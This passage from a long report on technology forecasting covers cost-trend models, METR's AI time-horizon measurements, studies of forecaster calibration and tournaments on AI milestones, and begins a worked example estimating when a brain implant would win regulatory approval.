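The narrow win for Wright's law is also less useful in a real forecast, because the law predicts cost at a given level of production. The hindcast could use actual production figures, but a forecaster has to predict production too. Total production had grown at a fairly steady rate for almost every technology, which explains why the two laws did about equally well. A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found the same thing. When one law was badly wrong about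 a technology, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, with beer, sodium, refined sugar and aluminium among the easiest to forecast. Errors also grew as forecasts reached further into the future. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of about a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

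### A random walk with drift

A forecaster who fits a line through the whole history has an awkward problem if the latest cost is well above it. Solar costs rose shortly before 2009, so the fitted line implied a sudden drop the following year. Farmer and Lafond avoided this by starting each forecast from the latest cost and applying the average past rate of change. They modelled cost as a random walk with drift:

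log p(t) = log p(t − 1) − r + n(t)

Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by r, the drift, and also moves by a random shock n(t). The typical size of a shock is K, the technology's volatility. The cost does not tend to return to its old trend line after a shock, so a shock that raises the cost also raises the forecast for every later year.

Forecasts can go wrong in two ways under this model. New shocks accumulate after the forecast, and the forecaster may have misjudged the drift because the history was short. If m is the number of past yearly changes used and h is the number of years ahead, the average squared error in the logarithm, measured in units of the estimated K², is:

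(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (h + h²/m)

The h inside the brackets comes from new shocks. The h²/m comes from misjudging the drift, and it dominates when h is larger than m, meaning that someone is forecasting further ahead than they can look back. The first fraction allows for having to estimate the volatility as well. For a technology with an estimated volatility of 10%, the formula gives these typical errors, as the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low:

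| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In most of the tests, they based each forecast on only five past changes in cost, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks tend to persist, so one bad year makes another more likely. When they added this persistence to the model, the predicted spread of errors matched the actual spread. Longer histories gave smaller errors, up to the 16 changes they tested in detail.

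This may make the method look better than it is, because the strength of the persistence was set to match the forecast errors, and a lower value estimated from the individual cost series did not fit. The effect is probably small, since this is a single number chosen using thousands of forecasts.

The bigger problem is that Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each full record, including the years hidden from the forecasts. They removed 13 others, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which costs would keep falling. They report that adding or removing data made little difference to their basic results, but anyone forecasting a young technology still has to allow for the chance that its trend will stop.

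The method can give probabilities for specific dates, which most old predictions lacked. Using the solar figures and 33 past changes, it gives a chance of about 14% that modules cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2018, rising to 50% in 2023 and 75% in 2030. It also gives a 5% chance that they cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

When a cost is falling quickly, an error in forecasting it has less effect on the predicted date. Transistor costs fell at a rate of 0.50 a year with a volatility of 0.24, so a typical shock was equivalent to about half a year's progress. For solar modules, a typical shock was equivalent to about a year and a half of progress. Allowing for persistent shocks, a forecast based on 16 past changes typically misses the date of a cost target ten years away by about three years for transistors and nine for solar modules. This may partly explain why computing forecasts did better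 than others in the scored collections.

### Models against experts

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend models with experts at forecasting the costs of six energy technologies. Earlier researchers had asked the experts for probability ranges, and Meng and Way's team made their own forecasts with Moore's and Wright's laws from various past years. The models' ranges contained the cost observed in 2019 more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to it.

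Part of that advantage came from the models' wider ranges. Meng and colleagues found that, in forecasts for 2030, experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier reviews in which experts' ranges were also too narrow, so that true values fell outside them too often. But the models' middle estimates were closer as well, which wider ranges can't explain.

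Both methods underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies, probably because government policies and market forces had changed the energy sector. In Farmer and Lafond's longest forecasts, by contrast, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted. Experts have also erred in both directions. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

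Trend models have also done well in tests outside energy. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the data from the next four years fell within the predicted ranges. But four years is a short test after 44 years of data, and very wide ranges would also have contained the new data.

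Extrapolating trends doesn't help much with a technology that has no history. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that experts are often the only source of information on emerging technologies because nobody has collected data yet. In 2001, brain implant researchers could count the neurons they recorded, but they had no series of product prices to extend.

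### Computing power and the brain

A trend in an input, such as computing power, gives a date for a new ability only if someone knows how much of the input that ability needs. If computing power doubles every D years, the wait is:

D × log₂(amount needed ÷ amount available)

Kurzweil reached his figure of 20 million billion calculations per second for the human brain by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. The roboticist Hans Moravec had instead scaled up from the processing done by the retina and arrived at about 100 million million instructions per second. If the two units are roughly comparable, Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's. Computing power would have to double between seven and eight times to grow by that factor, which would take about eight years if it doubles every year and fifteen if it doubles every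 two.

The doubling time is also uncertain. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* describes how the doubling time for components on a chip lengthened from one year to eighteen months and then to two years. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies the total by about a million, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about a thousand.

Supercomputers reached Kurzweil's figure a few years after his date of 2009, but human-level AI did not arrive at the same time. He had estimated how fast a fully developed brain works, leaving out the computing needed to find a program that could do the same things. Developers of language models later needed months of computing to train each model before anyone could use it.

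### From one hour to 27

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tries to measure ability directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines METR's measure, the time horizon, as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators first record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, most of which involve software. They then run the AI on the same tasks and fit a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to two hours of human work, which the AI usually finishes much faster.

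In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Twenty months at that pace is 2.9 doublings, which would give about seven hours by November 2026. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours that month, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

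METR had changed the tasks, which may be part of why the forecast looks too low by a factor of almost four. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks. These were needed because METR considered any reading above 16 hours on the previous set unreliable. An earlier update had the same problem on a smaller scale, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that changing the pool of tasks slightly changes the quantity being estimated.

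The size of the error is therefore uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error cancels out if it affects the first and last readings equally, but it may not if those readings come from different tasks.

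But progress was already ahead of the seven-month trend before the November change. The trend implied about three hours by February 2026. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released that month, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above three hours, so the March 2025 extrapolation was too slow, though the interval is too wide to say precisely by how much.

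Other reasonable ways of extending the trend would have come closer. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 historically.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | 7 hours |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 135 days | 23 hours |
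| 5 hours, November 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours |

The last row shows the benefit of starting from the latest reading, as the random walk does. The recent rate gave the better forecast here, but that would have been hard to know in August 2025. Using it would have required trusting a few months of data rather than six years of it, an approach that did worse for the costs of the 53 technologies.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. A month later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that this forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed more than 100 hours. November's 27 hours is much closer to the January median. The new tasks may be harder for AI than the old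 ones, which would make the February guess look worse than it was. But the January forecast had allowed for faster progress without relying on one very noisy reading.

### Task length on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear tests of success, which most jobs lack. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's figures for its own research work in October 2026. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, so the 50% horizon for this work is probably closer to two hours than to 27.

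In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's work and nine for Google's. Horizons estimated on METR's scale were more than thirty times as long. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for real work would lag by only about a year and a half, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and people who already know the work can be much faster.

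A forecaster who wants to predict when research will be automated therefore has the same difficulty as one who started from the brain's computing power. The time horizon is rising quickly, but nobody knows how long it would have to be on METR's tasks for AI to automate research. The open-ended tests from November suggest that task length is not the only obstacle. METR's staff asked AI models to design new evaluations and found none of the evaluations useful.

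## Tournaments and experiments on forecasting judgment

Any estimate of when research will be automated must therefore rely partly on judgement. Psychologists have tested judgements under uncertainty since the 1960s, at first with questions whose answers they could look up.

### Ranges that are too narrow

In the usual experiment, people estimate an unknown quantity, such as a country's car imports in a certain year, by giving a low and a high figure that they think have a 90% or 98% chance of containing the true value. About one true value in fifty should fall outside a 98% range. *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, describes a 1969 test of Harvard business students in which more than 40% fell outside. Other students gave ranges that should have missed only twice in a thousand, but these missed nearly as often as the 98%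 ranges.

Alpert and Raiffa then showed the students their results and gave them new questions. The miss rate fell by nearly half, to about a fifth. This was a large improvement from one round of feedback, but the miss rate was still about ten times what the students had claimed.

Professionals are also overconfident about their own industries. In *Managing Overconfidence* (1992), Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker report that money managers' 90% confidence ranges missed the correct answer about half the time. They also report that young geologists at Shell gave some wells a 40% chance of producing oil, but only one or two in ten of those wells did. Shell had the geologists practise on old wells whose results it already knew, and their calibration improved. Technology forecasters could practise on old inventions, but they would usually know how those had turned out.

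The form of a question also affects how overconfident people are. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers and said how sure they were. Forecasters may therefore be better calibrated when asked "Will this exist by 2035?" than "Between which years will this arrive?", although the experiments used general-knowledge questions, not forecasts.

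### The planning fallacy

People are also too optimistic about how long their own projects will take, a tendency that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 university students when they would finish their theses. Their predictions averaged 34 days, and their worst-case estimates averaged 49. They actually took 55.5 days on average, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted.

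In a later study, students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish an academic project. Only 13% of them finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. Their forecasts were badly calibrated even though they had given something close to a full probability distribution.

Buehler and colleagues found that people predicting when they will finish a task think through the steps of their plan and pay little attention to how long similar work took them before. They also found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's. The planning fallacy is therefore a good explanation for Neuralink's dates, which came from the company doing the work, but a poor one for the errors of panels, whose members mostly judge other people's projects and have often named dates that were too late.

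### Expert Political Judgment

Students and managers in these experiments each answered a few questions. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts he collected over about twenty years, starting in the 1980s, from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. The experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities, mostly on questions with three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same as a share of its budget.

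Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several baselines. The simplest was a "dart-throwing chimp" that gave every outcome the same probability. Others used the past frequency of each outcome, continued the latest trend or fitted a statistical model.

The experts were overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called nearly certain did not. Overall, their probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by roughly 15 percentage points. They were only modestly able to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not, predicting about a sixth of the variation in outcomes on short-term questions and an eighth on longer ones. In their own fields, they did hardly better than educated people from other fields, though both groups clearly beat undergraduates who had read a short briefing. Tetlock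 found no subject on which the experts clearly beat forecasts that simply continued the trend.

The experts had some ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, which the chimp lacked, but they lost much of that advantage by being too sure of themselves. The average expert's overall score therefore came out close to the chimp's. Many people summarise the book as showing that experts do no better than chance, which overstates this result. Scores also varied widely among experts. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, whom Tetlock called foxes, did much better than the "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea.

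Muehlhauser checked the scores and found that expert accuracy had moved towards chance less than he had expected from the common claim that it falls to chance after five years. The experts had made forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but most of the "long-term" ones in the 2005 book covered only three to five years, because few of the 10-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues reported some of those later results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change, even at short range. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the forecasts extended further ahead.

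The weapons result is the closest this research comes to testing long-range forecasts of when technologies will arrive, since a country's first bomb is an existing technology reaching a new place. But the researchers chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists could also watch which governments were working on a bomb, because the technology already existed. Nobody in 1988 could track work on a method of building AI that had yet to be invented.

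### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's first study showed which experts forecast well, but it could not show how to improve anyone's forecasting. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. Studies of old forecasts had lacked this kind of experiment.

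The training taught volunteers to start from past frequencies, combine several estimates and watch for common biases. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the training took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, reports that it improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of the four years. In the first year, people who worked in teams were 23% more accurate on average than those who worked alone.

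A 10% gain would bring a Brier score of 0.20 down to 0.18. That is useful for an hour's work, but it would not turn a poor forecaster into a good one. Selecting people made more difference. Each year the project took the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Because selection was not random, this advantage combines talent, effort and good teammates.

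In technology forecasting, 300 days is a short time. Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead.

### Combining four forecasts

The Good Judgment Project also gained accuracy by combining its volunteers' forecasts. Averaging helps because people's random errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The project then moved the average further from 50%. People who know they have only part of the evidence sensibly keep their estimates closer to 50%, and if the four could pool what they know, they might all be more confident. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. For example, a 70% chance is odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and squaring that gives 5.44, or an 84% chance.

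The right power depends on how much of their evidence the four share:

| What the four forecasters know | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| All have the same evidence | 70% |
| Some evidence is shared (odds squared, as an example) | 84% |
| Each started at 50% and has entirely separate evidence | 97% |

In the last row, the odds multiply to about 33 (1.5 × 2.33 × 2.33 × 4). The method is risky if somebody misjudges which row applies. Four people who read the same optimistic article can agree and all be wrong, and extremising would then make the error worse. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.49 for a forecast of 70%, 0.71 for 84% and 0.94 for 97%.

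A larger group of forecasters is not always more accurate. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with AI forecasting programs on Metaculus. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. A team of all 274 programs scored about 12 points below the professionals. A simple average gives bad forecasters the same weight as good ones, and it does not cancel errors that many forecasters share.

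### The 2022 tournament

Most of these questions were about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a tournament that also covered technology. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. FRI staff describe four stages of discussion, in which participants had an incentive to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved others' forecasts.

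By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI achieved on four of the questions. Three were about standard tests, and the fourth was about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

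| AI result | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. How badly this reflects on the superforecasters depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. If one cause drove all four, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the figure for the Olympiad alone. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the chance was probably much closer to 2.3%.

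The Olympiad question also shows how extremising can go wrong. Squaring the odds would have cut the superforecasters' 2.3% to about 0.06%. The forecasters agreed with one another partly because they were looking at the same history of slow progress.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Experts predicted faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

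Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and educated members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The FRI explains that both rules did well because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a very large gain. The median still did not clearly beat the trend rule, which had also beaten Tetlock's experts seventeen years earlier.

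### The panel on AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes the FRI's panel on AI, which surveys 339 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey. About half of the total variation in their forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so asking one expert for a range would miss about half of the variation.

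AI has already reached some milestones years before the panel expected. FrontierMath is a set of problems that could each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of them by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

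Programming forecasts failed even sooner. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps for a different set of problems. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that its set contained just 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Scores on such a small set are noisy, but the median forecast had still put this result about five years away.

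Forecasters misjudged AI's revenue and use at work as well as its test results. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the actual figure had passed $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. However, most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

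Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. That ranking does not hold for every question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, in spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

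Todd is also on the panel and made some of the same mistakes. Looking back, he found that he had often forecast a rate between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread low test scores. If a score tends to double at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but it looks like almost nothing.

### A solved problem that won't count yet

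The forecasts about Millennium Prize problems are harder to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Sceptics argued that these problems needed new concepts, which current AI could not produce. Optimists cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company might solve one in a year or a year and a half. As late as summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of a solution that year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

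OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof that September. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The panel's question allows such help if the five mathematicians judging it agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI.

But the question also requires the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, to recognise the solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that Clay waits at least two years after publication, so a proof published in September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. Mayland, who had found this rule, gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

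The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", and the experts' 10% will count as slightly too high. If the institute accepts the proof by 2030, their 20% for that year will count as much too low. Mayland did better than the median expert on both questions, partly by reading the rules. Reading the rules helps in a tournament, but it doesn't help a ministry that wants to know when AI will be able to do such mathematics.

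The panel's newest published survey, from May and June 2026, had a similar near miss. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, but this did not count because the company had already released them.

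The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to one of the panel's first questions, writing that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The experts had been asked to predict what the panel would say in 2030, and the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". An expert could be sure of that share and still think there was no chance of a majority choosing "rapid". After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*.

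### From months to decades

A good record on questions that resolve within a few months is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting twenty years ahead. Part of a superforecaster's advantage comes from following the news and revising often, but a revision comes too late for someone who has already acted on the forecast. Past frequencies are also most reliable when the world stays roughly the same, as it usually does over six months. A technology forecast for 2046, however, is largely a guess about what will have changed.

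In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views about the risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. If the accurate forecasters had held distinctive views, that would have been a reason to give those views more weight. Without such a pattern, short-term scores can't settle the argument about long-term risk. Skill may still transfer, since accurate forecasters could be better at long-term questions without all leaning toward higher or lower risk estimates.

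Those who think forecasting skill transfers to long-range questions reply that many good habits do not depend on the horizon. Mayland starts by checking what each word in a question means, looks up past frequencies, and then imagines having been wrong and asks why. These steps all apply to a question about 2046. Supporters of this view can also cite Tetlock's experts, whose accuracy fell only modestly between short-range questions and those of three to five years, and the 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, where knowledge of the subject still helped. These are reasonable grounds for preferring a calibrated forecaster to one with no record, but they are only weak support for believing that the calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges for 2046 will contain the truth 80% of the time.

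According to Astral Codex Ten, forecasting experts disagree about what the AI misses mean for this argument. Some think AI abilities rise together, so the many misses since 2022 amount to one big miss of a kind even calibrated forecasters sometimes make. Others think the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly is wrong for AI, and that people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, did better.

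The first view was easier to defend in 2023. By late 2025 the FRI had reported that forecasters had underestimated AI, and within weeks the panel underestimated it again, this time on programming. Forecasters who had learned from the first shared error should have raised their forecasts more. But a big idea that worked for four years of AI may not work for the next twenty, and the hedgehogs in Tetlock's study, who relied on big ideas to forecast politics, had the worst records.

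AI forecasters may eventually provide better evidence. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting contest is open to people and programs, but its questions ran for only about four months. Astral Codex Ten suggests removing everything an AI knows about recent events and then asking it to forecast them. Such a hindcast could test an AI's judgement on twenty-year forecasts without a twenty-year wait, but it would be difficult to ensure that the AI retained no information from the later years.

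## Building an estimate step by step, with a worked example

Until such tests exist, anyone forecasting a date twenty years away has to build the estimate step by step. Brain implants are a useful example because the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2005 wants to know when a regulator will first approve the sale of an implant that lets a paralysed person control a device with brain signals.

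The resolution criterion could read: "By the end of the stated year, at least one national medical regulator will have approved the sale of a surgically implanted device that records brain signals so that a person with paralysis can control a machine or their own muscles. Permission for a trial or approval for another purpose does not count."

Some real devices are borderline cases. In August 1997 the FDA (1997) approved the Freehand System, an implant that let people with quadriplegia open and close a hand. The user controlled it by moving the opposite shoulder, so it read no brain signals and fails the test. The clause about purpose matters for Precision Neuroscience's cortical interface, which the FDA cleared in 2025. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* treats that clearance as a milestone, but it was for temporary use in recording and stimulating the brain's surface,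 not for controlling machines.

### Four earlier implants

The forecaster now needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate. Here the class is electronic implants that act on nerves or the brain, had FDA approval by 2005, and have a known year of first human use.

| Device | First human use | FDA approval | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant | 1957 | 1984 | 27 |
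| Freehand System | 1986 | 1997 | 11 |
| Deep brain stimulator | 1987 | 1997 | 10 |
| Vagus nerve stimulator, for epilepsy | 1988 | 1997 | 9 |

Both cochlear dates come from *Cochlear implants in the United Kingdom*, which begins with two researchers in Paris who stimulated a hearing nerve directly. The FDA's announcement about Freehand mentions patients who had used it for up to 11 years, which gives a starting date of 1986. *Update on deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease* credits the surgeon Alim Benabid with introducing long-term, high-frequency stimulation in 1987, and Emory Report's *FDA approves 'pacemakers' for Parkinson's, epilepsy* dates the approval to August 1997. The vagus nerve dates come from *What happens in vagus*.

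Several of these dates are open to dispute. *A Five-Decade Text Mining Analysis of Cochlear Implant Research* puts the first cochlear implant in 1961, which makes the wait 23 years. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) dates the first deep brain implants to the 1970s, but *A Brief History of Neuromodulation* puts them in the early 1960s, when doctors tried the method for pain. The end date is also open to dispute, because the 1997 approval covered tremor and approval for the other symptoms of Parkinson's disease followed in 2002, according to *Neurosurgical management of non-spastic movement disorders*.

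The class is also smaller than it looks, because three of the four approvals came within about six weeks of each other. *Advances in Neurology Stimulate FDA Device Approvals* (1997), an article in the trade magazine MD&DI, lists those three and a device for incontinence as four neurostimulators approved in six months. If the regulator had simply become more receptive that year, the three short durations are closer to one observation than three. Most of the waiting happened before the FDA had anything to review. The FDA received the application for the vagus nerve stimulator in January and approved it in July (FDA, 1997), so the review took less than six months of the nine years.

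### From durations to probabilities

Let F(t) be the share of successful programmes that win approval within t years of first human use. A simple way to get F(t) from four numbers is to fit a lognormal curve, a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the duration. It treats durations of twice the median and half the median as equally likely. The fitted median is 12.8 years, and about two-thirds of durations should fall between 8 and 21 years. Counting from 2004, when BrainGate had its first patient, F is 7% by 2010, 38% by 2015 and 86% by 2026.

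Those figures assume that the programme eventually wins approval, because the class includes only approved devices. The forecaster therefore needs s, the share of programmes that ever win approval.

Marcus, Payne and colleagues (2016), in *Regulatory approval of new medical devices*, followed up 218 devices whose first clinical studies appeared between 2000 and 2004. By August 2015, 99 of them (45%) had FDA clearance or approval. The share was 47% for implants and 40% for neurological devices, of which there were only 15. It was 58% for devices that companies developed alone and 11% for those that universities developed alone.

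For a new kind of brain implant, 45% is too high. Of the 99 successes, 78 used a fast route for devices "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and nothing on the market in 2005 resembled BrainGate. Also, 43 of the 99 were approved before the clinical study came out, so their outcome was already known. Removing those 43 leaves 56 successes among 175 devices, or 32%. Removing the 78 fast-route devices instead leaves 21 among 140, or 15%, which is probably too low because many of the failures would also have been eligible for the fast route.

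Other evidence also points to a low share. Serruya (2014), in *Bottlenecks to clinical translation of direct brain-computer interfaces*, argued that after decades of research only cochlear implants and deep brain stimulation had brought patients any appreciable benefit. Researchers had been trying to build electronic vision since the 1960s, and Loeb (2018), in *Neural Prosthetics*, describes how work on implants in the visual cortex slowed to a stop. An s of 30% seems reasonable, but the data don't rule out 15% or 45%.

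The chance that one programme wins approval within t years is then s × F(t). For 2015 that is 0.30 × 0.38, or about 11%.

### More than one programme

The question asks about *any* implant, and Cyberkinetics was not alone. Neural Signals had been testing its own device, and other groups were likely to follow. If k programmes each have the same chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one wins approval is:

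1 − (1 − sF)^k

With three programmes, all counted from 2004 for simplicity, the chance by 2015 rises from 11% to 31%.

The programmes' outcomes are unlikely to be independent, though, because all of them faced the same technical problems, the same few regulators and the same small market. If one of these obstacles stopped BrainGate, it would probably stop the others too. At the opposite extreme, all three succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success is no higher with three programmes than with one. The last column of the table takes the midpoint of the two extremes, for lack of a better way to choose.

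| By the end of | F(t) | One programme | Three, independent | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| 2015 | 38% | 11% | 31% | 21% |
| 2026 | 86% | 26% | 59% | 42% |

A fixed number of programmes also leaves out those that start later, such as the one that produced NEO. If one more programme began human tests every five years from 2009, the independent figure for 2015 would hardly change, but the figure for 2026 would rise from 59% to 73%.

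### Evidence about this device in particular

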